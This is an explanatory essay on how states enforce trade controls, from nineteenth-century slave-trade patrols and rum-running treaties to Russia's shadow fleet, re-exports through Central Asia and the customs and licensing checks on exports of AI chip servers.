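Britain outlawed its own slave trade in 1807 and then tried to suppress other countries' trade. During the Napoleonic Wars its navy could search neutral ships as a belligerent, but that right ended with the peace of 1815. A British vessel later captured a French slaver, *Le Louis*, after its crew resisted by force, and a colonial court condemned the ship. In *Le Louis* (1817), the High Court of Admiralty in London reversed that decision because an Act of Parliament could not override foreigners' rights under the law of nations. The judge, Sir William Scott, recognized no general right to search another state's ships in peacetime.

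Britain then had to get consent one country at a time. It made detailed treaties on search and seizure with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, according to Securing Europe, a research project on nineteenth-century security. Courts with judges from both countries tried the captured ships. Under the early treaties, the courts could generally condemn a ship only if it had enslaved people on board, so a captain could wait safely off the African coast with shackles but no captives. Once he had captives on board, he had a reason to throw them into the sea if a cruiser caught up with him.

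Later treaties contained an equipment clause, which let the courts condemn a ship for carrying the equipment and supplies of a slaver. These included shackles, open gratings on the hatches, planks for an extra deck, and far more water or food than the crew could need. The Dutch accepted such a clause in the early 1820s, Spain in 1835 and Portugal in 1842.

Slavers responded by changing flags. When Spain accepted the clause, many Spanish traders switched to the Portuguese flag, and when Britain acted against Portuguese ships too, some switched to the American flag. The United States did not grant Britain a right of search until 1862.

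Historians commonly credit the Royal Navy with capturing about 1,600 ships and freeing about 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860. By 1850 some 40,000 freed people were living in and around Freetown, in Sierra Leone. But slavers embarked roughly three million Africans for the Atlantic crossing after 1807, so the navy freed about one in twenty. That share understates the navy's effect, because capturing an empty ship under the equipment clause freed nobody. Even so, the trade to Brazil, the largest market, collapsed only after 1850, when Brazil began to enforce its own ban under British pressure.

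### One hour's sailing

The United States also needed a treaty before it could stop British rum ships outside its waters. In 1924 Britain agreed not to object if American officers boarded private British-flagged vessels to look for smuggled liquor, provided they were within one hour's sailing of the American coast. If a second boat was to take the liquor ashore, the hour was measured at that boat's speed.

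The second part of the rule covered ships that transferred their cargo to launches offshore. A steamer that could make 10 knots and meant to land its own cargo was safe from seizure more than 10 nautical miles out. If it was waiting for launches that could make 30 knots, the Coast Guard could seize it up to 30 nautical miles out. In return, British liners could bring their own liquor into American ports under seal.

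In 1929 the US Coast Guard sank the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian rum schooner, more than 200 miles from the coast after a long chase. A joint commission later found the sinking unjustified and recommended that the United States apologise and pay Canada $25,000.

### Article 110 and the missiles for Yemen

The modern rules are in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or really has the same nationality as the warship. The boarding party checks the papers first and may search further if it is still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owners are due compensation.

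Neither arms smuggling nor sanctions evasion is on the list. In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, which was flying no flag, and found Scud missiles from North Korea hidden under sacks of cement. The boarding was lawful. But no rule prohibited the sale of the missiles, which Yemen said it had bought, and the United States let the ship deliver them.

The following year the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. More than a hundred states have since joined it, promising to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods. The initiative is a political commitment and creates no new right to board ships. The United States therefore signed separate boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under the Liberian agreement,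 American officers may assume consent to board if Liberia does not reply within two hours of acknowledging their request to confirm a ship's nationality. The agreements cover weapons programmes, so they would not help stop servers bound for an ordinary commercial data centre.

### North Korea

The United Nations Security Council can go further than any group of flag states because its decisions bind every UN member. In 2017 it banned ship-to-ship transfers of goods to or from North Korean vessels. It also capped North Korea's refined oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year starting in 2018, less than some tankers can carry in one voyage.

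The resolutions still require the flag state's consent before another state may inspect a suspected ship on the high seas. If the flag state refuses, it must order the ship to a suitable port for inspection. An early American draft would have let navies use force against certain listed ships, but the Council did not adopt that part. States must seize ships in their own ports, and may seize them in their territorial waters, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the ships took part in banned trade.

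Enforcement thus often has to wait for a port call. In October 2017 the Hong Kong-registered tanker *Lighthouse Winmore* loaded refined oil at Yeosu in South Korea and transferred about 600 tonnes of it to a North Korean ship at sea. South Korean officials seized the tanker only when it returned to Yeosu the next month. A tanker that avoids ports where officials are willing to act may escape any penalty.

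A UN panel of experts used satellite images, shipping records and reports from governments to document such transfers. It repeatedly published governments' estimates that oil deliveries had exceeded the cap. Those governments had counted tankers' visits to North Korean ports and assumed how full each tanker was. China and Russia disputed the estimates. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October. It publishes reports, but it has no UN mandate, and other governments have no duty to answer its questions.

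### Tankers without a flag

Western sanctions on Russian oil have produced a "shadow fleet" of mostly ageing tankers with obscure owners. The EU had sanctioned nearly 700 of them by July 2026. Sanctioning a foreign ship does not give an EU navy the right to board it, so European governments have mostly justified boardings by citing doubts about the ship's flag.

In September 2025 French forces detained the tanker *Boracay*, which was flying the flag of Benin. Prosecutors opened a case over missing proof of nationality and the crew's refusal to obey orders. Hirado.hu's *Szabadon engedték a francia hatóságok a feltartóztatott orosz tankerhajót* (2025) reports that the ship left within a week, apparently still bound for India, and that only the captain had to answer in court.

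British marines boarded the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel on 14 June 2026. Earlier that month, under pressure from European governments, Cameroon had struck it and about 35 other vessels off its register (Morgan, *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement*, 2026). That pressure helped create the legal ground for the boarding. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) cites Article 110 as that ground but places the boarding in British territorial waters, although Article 110 is a rule for the high seas. In its own waters Britain has to rely on domestic law, limited by foreign ships' right of passage. The boarding party included National Crime Agency officers, who used domestic powers.

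In July 2026 the EU authorised its Indian Ocean mission to board tankers it suspected of flying false flags (Höller 2026, *EU naval mission will now intercept Russian shadow tankers*). On 12 October France stopped another suspect in that ocean, the *DF Peak*, and directed it towards the French island of Réunion for investigation (The Kyiv Independent 2026, *EU naval operation boards Arabian Sea Russian shadow fleet ship*; PortNews, *EU leaders weigh wider voluntary boardings in shadow fleet crackdown*, from the Russian trade press). A month later the EU's Mediterranean mission, IRINI, boarded the *Midag* under Article 110, confirmed that its flag was false and let it continue (The Insider 2026, *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker*).

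IRINI has no port where it can hold a ship, so it depends on a member state to offer one and bear the cost. In 2025, 442 sanctioned Russian tankers passed through its area. By early November 2026 it had boarded ships six times to check their flags, according to The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia's "shadow fleet" has no port* (2026). Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the outlet that most detained tankers resume their voyages after days or weeks. In the break-even formula for smugglers, such a boarding raises the running costs, c, but hardly changes q, the chance of losing the cargo.

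European states nonetheless seized more than a dozen suspected tankers in 2026, according to The National's *EU naval force boards Russian shadow-fleet tanker in Arabian Sea* (2026). The owners can respond as the slavers did, by registering their ships under another flag. A tanker that joins the Russian register is no longer stateless, and boarding it risks a confrontation with Russia. Estonia faced such a confrontation in May 2025, when it tried to divert a suspected tanker and gave up after Russia sent a fighter jet.

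The United States has acted on other grounds in the Caribbean. In November 2025 the destroyer *Stockdale* repeatedly moved into the path of the *Seahorse*, a tanker carrying Russian naphtha to Venezuela. American officials would not say whether the destroyer had blocked the tanker or only shadowed it, and they claimed no right to board. The tanker turned back three times before reaching port, according to gCaptain's *After U.S. Navy Standoff, Russian Tanker Finally Reaches Venezuela* (2025). In December American forces seized another tanker, the *Skipper*, off Venezuela. Officials cited a warrant from an American court, and Guyana said the ship had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag.

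### Cargo that flies

A smuggler of advanced AI chips does not need a ship, because flying them adds little to their price. A packed server with eight chips might weigh 200 kilograms and sell for $300,000. If air freight costs $10 a kilogram, flying the server would cost $2,000, or less than 1 per cent of its price. Flying a tonne of crude oil at the same rate would cost $10,000, many times what the oil is worth.

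Nobody can board an aircraft in flight, and the law of the sea contains no right to visit one. A state may order a civil aircraft in its airspace to land, but it has no such authority over foreign aircraft above the high seas. Even if the servers went by sea, an American warship would have no ground in peacetime to stop a properly registered container ship sailing from Malaysia to China, unless the flag state agreed.

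Inspectors therefore have to open the crate on the ground, at the airport of departure or at a stop along the way. In 2016 the Security Council required every state to inspect all cargo passing through its territory, including its airports, on the way to or from North Korea. No resolution requires the same for chips bound for China, and China could veto one.

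## How do third countries turn a banned shipment into a lawful-looking one?

An inspector who opens the crate may find nothing wrong, because the goods match the invoice and the buyer named on it is in a country where the sale is legal. Until April 2026, for example, a European firm that could not sell a computer-controlled machine tool to Russia could often sell the same tool to Kyrgyzstan. Customs officers had little basis for stopping the shipment without evidence that the tool would be sent on to Russia.

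### What a transit country supplies

Besides providing a lawful first destination, a third country has traders who can break the paper trail. A trading firm there buys the goods and resells them under its own invoice, a practice called re-invoicing. The exporter's records then end with the trader, and the importer's records start with the trader. The goods do not have to change route. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) describes a major American electronics brand whose products were made in Asia and sold to Russia through a trading company in Ireland. After March 2022, the Irish sales almost disappeared. Traders in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Türkiye and elsewhere took over, and they were soon selling Russia about as many of the brand's products as it had imported before the war.

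A trader can also misdescribe the goods, for example by declaring an industrial x-ray machine, which falls under EU sanctions on Russia, as a dentist's x-ray machine, which does not (Javorcik 2023).

Many trading hubs have free zones, areas that the host country treats as outside its customs territory. A firm can store goods there, split or repack them and ship them out again without paying duty, often with less paperwork than an ordinary import needs. Dubai was such a hub for the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology. In 2003 a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts that were later sent towards Libya for its secret uranium programme. The factory said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. They went to a trading company in Dubai and then onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The owner agreed to divert the ship to Taranto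 in Italy, where inspectors found the parts that October.

Company registers often list a firm's directors without showing who controls it. The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan* describes a Kyrgyz company, Interstyle Plus, and its Russian partner, both under American sanctions for procuring Czech machine tools. Reporters found that the two firms' founders had competed on the same fishing team, a link no company register would have shown. Several businesses may also share the work of importing banned goods. In October 2026 the EU blacklisted two Turkish trading firms, a Russian customs broker and a Russian payment agent over such imports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on oil sanctions evasion* (2026).

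The transit country's government may have good reason to leave the trade alone. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, calculate that the extra exports from advanced economies through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022 equalled 8 to 11 per cent of those countries' annual output. Local firms keep only their fees and margins, not the full value of the goods, but even a small share of that value matters to a small economy.

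### Profit or alliance

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes two ways that third countries help a country under sanctions. Firms in a third country may trade with the target because the sanctions have made that trade unusually profitable. Early's main example is the UAE, whose merchants sold Iran goods that American firms could not. A government may also support the target for political reasons and bear the cost itself, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba.

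A state can try to stop commercial sanctions-busting by fining the traders or cutting them off from banks, which makes the trade less profitable. These measures are much less effective against a patron state that already accepts losses to support the sanctioned country. Early also found that American allies were often among the commercial sanctions-busters. They have large, open economies with many traders, and their governments can expect the United States to hesitate before punishing an ally. Türkiye, a NATO member that has not joined the sanctions on Russia, fits this pattern.

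When the EU first restricted exports to Kyrgyzstan over re-exports to Russia, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Kyrgyzstan was being loyal to its own interests rather than to Russia, according to RTVI's *Это не верность России*. He called the risk it was taking justified because the benefit was larger.

### Hong Kong and the incentive to evade

Ports such as Hong Kong and Singapore are entrepôts, places that import goods mainly to export them again. Most of this trade is innocent. Merchants in these ports know buyers and sellers in many countries, and it can be cheaper to combine small cargoes in one large port.

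Some of the trade exists to evade rules, however. Suppose goods worth V face a tariff rate t in the destination country. A trader who sends them through an entrepôt pays an extra handling cost h but avoids a share a of the tariff. The detour pays when

a × t × V > h.

If the goods are worth 100, the detour costs 6 and the trader avoids half the tariff, the detour saves money at any tariff above 12 per cent. Because the cost of the detour and the share of the tariff avoided differ between goods and traders, a higher tariff should push more of the trade through the entrepôt.

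Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, tested this on exports to mainland China from 1996 to 2001. China charged the same tariff on foreign goods whether they came directly or through Hong Kong, so the detour had no legal tax advantage. For each product, the economists compared the tariff with the share of exports to China that went through Hong Kong. In their benchmark estimate, each additional percentage point of tariff raised that share by 0.29 percentage points. At an average tariff of 19 per cent, this comes to 5.5 points, or almost a quarter of all the trade that went through Hong Kong.

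Products with high tariffs might also need a specialist middleman. To rule this out, Fisman and colleagues looked at what happened to the same product when its tariff changed. The effect remained but fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points, which would reduce the evasion share from a quarter to between 9 and 14 per cent. They found no such relationship among products that nearly always entered China tariff-free under legal exemptions, and so offered no tariff to evade. This is good evidence that evasion accounts for part of the trade, though a quarter is at the high end of the estimates.

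Under an export ban, traders profit from the price gap between the lawful and forbidden markets instead of from avoiding a tariff. Evading a ban is also easier in one respect, because the destination country usually welcomes the goods, whereas a tariff evader has to get past customs officers in the country collecting the tariff.

### Rationing the neutrals, 1914–1918

At the start of the First World War, Britain could stop ships bound for Germany, but several neutral countries had ports near Germany. Rotterdam was near the mouth of the Rhine, Germany's main waterway, and Danish and Swedish ports were a short crossing from German ones. Under the doctrine of continuous voyage, Britain could seize cargo bound for a neutral port if it could show that the cargo was going on to Germany. Cotton was hard to trace once a Dutch merchant had added it to his stock.

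American trade returns show how fast the routes changed. Exports to Germany fell from about $345 million in the year to June 1914 to about $29 million in the following year. Exports to the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from about $188 million to $330 million. The rise equals 45 per cent of the fall, but not all of the extra goods went on to Germany, because the neutrals also had to replace supplies from some of their usual sources.

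Britain wanted assurances that goods shipped to the Netherlands would stay there, but the Dutch government could not give them without favouring one side in the war. In November 1914, Dutch bankers, shipowners and merchants therefore founded a private company, the Netherlands Overseas Trust, to provide them. An importer signed a contract with the trust promising to keep the goods in the country, and put up a financial guarantee. The trust then became the official recipient of the cargo, and British patrols let it through. An importer whose goods turned up in Germany could lose the guarantee and his access to future shipments. Hardly anyone could import by sea without the trust, so Dutch merchants ended up policing one another on Britain's behalf.

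The contracts covered imported goods but not what Dutch farmers produced, so farmers could feed their animals on imported fodder and sell the butter, cheese and pork to Germany, which paid well. In 1916 Britain negotiated an agreement to buy a share of the Dutch farm surplus, largely to keep it from the Germans.

Britain also began to ration each neutral country's imports. Officials estimated how much of a product a country had consumed before the war by subtracting its re-exports from its imports. If it had imported 100 tonnes and re-exported 30, its ration was 70 tonnes, and Britain presumed that anything above that was for Germany. Officials therefore didn't have to prove where each cargo was going. But a neutral country could still eat its imported ration and sell its own produce to Germany. Rationing could also be unfair to a country that had bought from Germany by land before the war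 and now needed more by sea.

In March 1916 Britain added the navicert, or navigation certificate. The idea came from Robert Skinner, the American consul general in London. An American exporter applied to the British embassy in Washington before loading the cargo. British officials checked the recipient and how much of its ration the recipient's country had left, and an approved cargo could usually pass the patrols without much delay. The system was voluntary, but a cargo without a certificate could be detained for a long time. Britain was in effect issuing export licences for another country's goods. It revived navicerts in the Second World War and made them compulsory from 1940.

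These measures angered neutral governments. In April 1916 Sweden made it illegal for its traders to give such guarantees to a foreign power without permission. In July Britain published a blacklist that included more than eighty American firms, which President Woodrow Wilson privately called "the last straw". Congress gave him powers to retaliate, but he never used them. Britain's own trade leaked too. Rear Admiral Montagu Consett, who had been naval attaché in Scandinavia, complained in *The Triumph of Unarmed Forces* (1923) that British merchants had supplied neutrals with goods that helped to sustain Germany.

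Neutral countries' trade with Germany shrank much further after the United States entered the war in April 1917 and restricted its own exports to them. Until then, Britain had been trying to control neutral buyers while the United States, their largest neutral supplier, was eager to sell to them. Pressure on the neutrals also became much harsher, and in March 1918 the American and British governments took over the Dutch merchant ships in their ports.

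### A computer and eight machine tools

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept a shared list of technology that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc without common agreement. They managed the list through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was not based on a treaty. Each member licensed and policed its own exporters.

In 1983 the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation supplied a powerful VAX 11/782 computer to a company in South Africa, with the approval of the American authorities. But Richard Müller, a West German businessman, controlled the South African company, which shipped the machine towards Sweden, from where it could go on to the Soviet Union. In November, at the request of the United States, West German customs officers seized containers from the Swedish freighter *Elgaren* in Hamburg. Swedish officers then seized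 others that had already reached Sweden.

Each leg of the journey looked ordinary, so a routine inspection would probably have missed the shipment. The seizure depended on intelligence about the buyer and on help from two foreign customs services. Sweden was neutral and did not belong to CoCom. In 1985 Congress allowed easier licensing for countries outside the group that adopted comparable controls, to give them a reason to cooperate.

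In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, a false description got the goods through an ally's licensing system, so the sellers needed no transit country. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union eight large machine tools that could shape ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the computer controls. The four most advanced tools could move along nine axes at once, far beyond the CoCom limit. Toshiba Machine described them on the licence application as a simpler model that the rules allowed, and Kongsberg also understated what its controls could do.

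No inspector noticed the sale, but an employee of a Japanese trading firm involved in it wrote to CoCom in late 1985. The Japanese authorities at first accepted the company's denial. The affair became public in 1987, and in 1988 the US Congress barred imports from the two offending firms for three years.

It is still unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. American officials blamed them for making Soviet submarines quieter, but the Soviet Union had launched quieter submarines before the machines arrived. A Norwegian police investigation also found that firms in other Western countries had sold similar tools to the Soviet Union. Eight machines would be hard to notice in trade statistics, though they may have been all the shipyard needed.

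### Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States and their allies banned the export of many technologies, machines and luxury goods to Russia. Within weeks, European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan began to surge. These countries share a customs union with Russia, so goods can enter Russia from them with few checks. Brookings found that Germany and Italy were the main sources of the surge within the EU, although these sales were a tiny share of each country's total exports.

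To separate this trade from ordinary growth, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov make three comparisons at once: sanctioned goods with other goods, the months before the sanctions with the months after, and exports to the three countries with exports to the rest of the world. On this basis, European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 25 to 45 per cent. New routes appeared within two to four months.

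About half of the additional goods seem never to have arrived. European customs recorded exports that the destination countries never recorded as imports. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had previously recorded 89 to 110 per cent of the European vehicle parts that exporters reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30 per cent. The missing trade with the three countries came to more than $2 billion a year. Lorries from Europe to Central Asia normally cross Russia, so a seller who unloads the goods there saves the cost of hauling them to Central Asia and back.

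Even so, the three countries replaced, on average, less than 10 per cent of the sanctioned goods that Russia had stopped receiving directly from the EU and Britain. But for more than 450 products, the extra exports were over half of what Russia had lost, and for portable computers they exceeded the whole loss. Smuggling goods under false descriptions seems to have mattered less than re-exporting them. Exports of products resembling the sanctioned ones also rose, but the economists found no sign that false descriptions were important overall.

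Chupilkin and colleagues studied brands using Russian customs records, which give the brand and seller of each import from outside the customs union. By 2023, middlemen in neutral countries had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods. Russian buyers also switched to brands from China and other neutral countries, which made up for a further 39 per cent of the loss in industrial goods and 23 per cent in dual-use goods. In total, about 60 per cent of the lost trade in industrial goods was replaced, and a little over 40 per cent in dual-use goods. More than half of this replacement was substitution rather than leakage, since buying a Chinese lathe instead of a German one breaks no European law.

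*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate for the sanctioning countries. It finds that suppliers outside the coalition fully replaced a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of strategic ones. But these shares give every product equal weight, regardless of how much it is traded.

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows fifty types of goods that the coalition considers most critical to Russian weapons. The value of Russia's imports of these goods has fallen by more than half, even though its factories need more of them in wartime. China now supplies about 75 per cent of what remains, up from 25 to 30 per cent before the war. For two important kinds of chips, Hong Kong took over from the coalition countries as supplier, which suggests that many of the chips are still Western products. Russia no longer publishes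 detailed trade data, so the figures come from its suppliers, but those from the UAE are missing and those from Hong Kong are incomplete. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that the data still cover 97 to 98 per cent of the trade. However, the gaps are where one would expect rerouting, so the true fall may be smaller.

### What the detour costs

When sanctions raise prices, the value of trade understates how far quantities have fallen. In 2024, Russia was spending 76 per cent more on ball bearings from China than in 2021 but receiving 13 per cent fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, so the price per unit had roughly doubled. Someone looking only at value would conclude that China had more than made up the shortfall.

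Estimates of the mark-up depend on which goods are compared. A Bank of Finland paper, *From sanctions to price surges* (2025), finds that unit prices of sanctioned goods sold to Russia rose by 40 to 60 per cent relative to other exports. In the study of brands, Western-branded imports rose in price by about 25 per cent relative to neutral brands of the same product.

Risinger and Hilgenstock give the largest figure, finding that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 per cent more for the critical goods than China's other customers did. Part of that gap existed before the war, and some may reflect Russian buyers choosing better versions of the same product. Across all of Russia's suppliers, the premium over world prices has been below 50 per cent for most of the war. Still, China's prices look more like the profitable trade Early describes than like aid to an ally.

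Middlemen take much of the extra money that Russian buyers pay. Chupilkin and colleagues report that unit prices of European exports to the three customs-union countries rose by only about 3 per cent, while prices of those countries' exports to Russia rose by around 70 per cent. Part of the larger rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive goods. Such margins also attract new traders. Nearly a quarter of Russia's imports of Western brands came through combinations of brand, product and exporting country that had not existed before the sanctions.

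### When one route closes

The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023. Dual-use goods then went missing less often than expected from the trend for other goods, but some still did. The EU's auditors found that goods had first gone mainly through Türkiye, Armenia and Kazakhstan, and that new evasion hubs later appeared in Southeast Asia, according to Diário de Notícias' *Sanções da Europa à Rússia são eficazes, mas russos contornam parte*. Smugglers have also moved restricted AI chips through Southeast Asia.

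Goods kept reaching Russia through Kyrgyzstan long after 2023. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU were about nine times their pre-war level, and its exports of such goods to Russia were about thirteen times theirs. Pre-war trade was small, so these multiples show that goods were passing through but not how much of Russia's demand they met. In April 2026 the EU responded by banning sales of computer-controlled metalworking machines and certain communications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The ban was the first use of a power created in 2023 as a "last resort measure", according to the Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*.

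The EU can use this power without proving that any particular firm broke the law, but all 27 member states have to agree. Diplomats told RFE/RL that Germany, a large supplier of such machines, might object (*Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*). The ban also leaves routes through Kyrgyzstan's neighbours open. Three months later the EU put two Kazakh companies, three Kyrgyz companies and a Kyrgyz bank on its sanctions and export-control lists (Ismailov 2026, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*).

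Secondary sanctions punish foreigners who deal with the target, and are meant to deter every route at once. In December 2023 the United States authorised them against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China, though one might expect a rise if sellers had demanded more for the risk. This is weak evidence that the sanctions failed, because a bank that fears them may refuse a payment altogether, and the prices don't include sales that never happened.

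Other evidence suggests that banks do make a difference. Rerouting through the Caucasus and Central Asia was much less common for goods usually traded on letters of credit, under which a bank in each country checks the deal and guarantees payment. *A game of cat and mouse*, from the Polish research centre OSW, describes financial restrictions as the most effective measures so far, but argues that closing every channel is impossible.

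Some of the displacement of trade happens within the sanctions coalition. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) warns of "forum-shopping" between member states that enforce the same rules differently. Companies deliberately move their business to countries with looser checks, according to news.at's *EU-Rechnungshof kritisiert Umsetzung der Russland-Sanktionen*. A trader who finds a lenient customs office in the EU may not need a third country to get lawful-looking papers.

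## What can customs officers and licensing agencies check?

Customs officers cannot open most of the boxes that pass through a port or airport, so even strict ones work mainly from documents. When AI servers leave the United States, licensing officials may also have reviewed the sale, and they can visit the buyer before or after delivery. Apart from these visits, officials mostly compare documents written by the exporter and the buyer with one another.

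### From classification to inspection

The exporter classifies its own goods. For a server, it looks up the chips' performance in the manufacturer's specifications and works out whether the server falls under entry 4A090 of the US control list. An exporter that is unsure can ask BIS for a ruling. A false classification is fairly easy to prove once someone opens the box and reads the model number.

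The goods also need a tariff code, which customs services around the world use for duties and statistics. Tariff codes group goods by kind, and performance makes little difference, so a server with eight advanced AI chips and an ordinary office server can both come under heading 8471, which covers computers. American filings also include the control-list entry, but customs officers in the next country may see only the tariff code and a phrase such as "computer parts".

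Exporters must generally submit an electronic export filing for goods worth more than $2,500 and for licensed goods of any value. For air cargo, the deadline is two hours before departure. Avellar and Grunewald explain that when the system accepts a filing, it issues a transaction number as proof. An exporter can get this number before any official has confirmed that the buyer exists.

US customs uses software to select cargo for a closer look, for example because a name resembles one on a list of restricted parties. When smuggling is rare, even good software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million shipments are illegal, and the software flags half of those but also 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It then flags 50 illegal shipments and about 10,000 lawful ones, so officers must open about 200 shipments for each illegal one they find.

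Customs officers may also open an illegal shipment and see nothing wrong. They can catch a server declared as a cheaper machine, or a box with more chips than the invoice lists, but they cannot tell from an inspection that a correctly described server will leave the buyer's warehouse a week later. To stop that kind of shipment, they usually need a tip, such as the one that led West German customs to the VAX computer in Hamburg.

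### What a licence review adds

If a sale needs a licence, officials can check the buyer before the goods ship. BIS shares applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally have 30 days to respond. The exporter must name the parties to the sale and often attaches an end-user statement, in which the buyer says how it will use the goods and promises not to pass them on without permission. Reviewers can compare these claims with intelligence reports and earlier applications, which an officer at an airport rarely has time to do.

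Reviewers can also attach conditions to a licence. Under the January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China, the recipient must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. A third party must also test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The test can confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, but not that the recipient will screen its users honestly.

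Ownership is harder to check than performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement depends on the buyer's parent company, so an exporter has to find out who the parent is, which the delivery address does not show. Checking names against the Entity List also does little to catch a listed firm that buys through a subsidiary with a different name.

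In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Two months later it suspended this rule for a year, with the option to prolong the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Even in force, the rule would miss a front company whose registered owner is a friend of the real buyer.

If such a front company signs a false end-user statement, the exporter copies the company's name into the licence application and the export filing, and the forwarder copies it onto the air waybill, the transport document for air freight. The four documents then match because the name in each came from the front company.

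Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building. The trace would also use carriers' tracking data and warehouses' receiving records, which come from other firms and are harder to fake together. But a warehouse's receiving record shows only that the servers arrived. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, and expect them to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

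### Asking the buyer's government

During the Cold War, CoCom members dealt with this problem by involving the buyer's government. A West German firm that wanted a controlled American machine applied to its own government for an import certificate, promising to bring the machine into West Germany and not to send it elsewhere without permission. The government stamped the certificate, the buyer sent it to the American exporter, and the exporter submitted it with the licence application. After delivery, West German customs could issue a delivery verification to confirm that the machine had arrived.

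This gave American officials a statement from someone other than the buyer, and a buyer who broke the promise could face prosecution at home. Some countries outside CoCom, including Switzerland, also issued certificates. But the delivery verification confirmed only that the machine had arrived, so a buyer could still re-export it later. A front company could also get a genuine certificate by lying to its own government.

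The United States dropped most of these requirements after the Cold War. For many licensed sales to China, BIS still requires a similar document, an end-user statement from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. The statement is of little use when the goods are declared as going to another country, such as Malaysia.

### Visiting the buyer

BIS can also send officers to check in person. In a pre-licence check, an officer finds out whether the buyer is a real business that could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery to see whether the goods are there.

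Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective. In the procedure they describe, the buyer provides a list of serial numbers, a plan of the server racks and its receiving records in advance, and inspectors check a random sample of the machines. The sample can be small. If 5 per cent of the servers delivered to a large site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 45 of them at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But the buyer can move the servers after the visit or use dummy machines to deceive the inspectors.

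Inspectors also need to know which machines should be at a site. Licence applications and export filings give BIS a running total of what exporters have shipped, but they don't show what a site holds today, and BIS's record-keeping rules do not generally require buyers to keep inventory logs. Data centres with "validated end user" status had to keep such logs and report twice a year, but the November 2026 rule abolished that status.

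A foreign government can refuse or delay a visit. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a visit for 60 days, the bureau would put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export to that buyer. After another 60 days it could move the buyer to the Entity List. The threat is useful against an established company, but a front company can close and start again under another name.

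BIS has fewer than 600 employees to control exports of everything from chemicals to machine tools. It receives around 40,000 licence applications a year and carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023. About a dozen of its export control officers work abroad, and agents fly out from the United States to make further visits. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. At two visits a week, an officer would make about a hundred a year across all controlled products.

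Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little for the bureau's work. They would rather have exporters and accredited private auditors do more of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting auditors. An auditor paid by the exporter might also be reluctant to find problems.

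### What the exporter had to know

Since BIS can visit so few buyers, it relies on exporters to question them. Its published red flags include a customer who will not explain the end use, an order that does not fit the customer's business, an offer of cash for an expensive item and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Under the data-centre part of the November 2026 rule, BIS presumes that an exporter that leaves such a red flag unresolved has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

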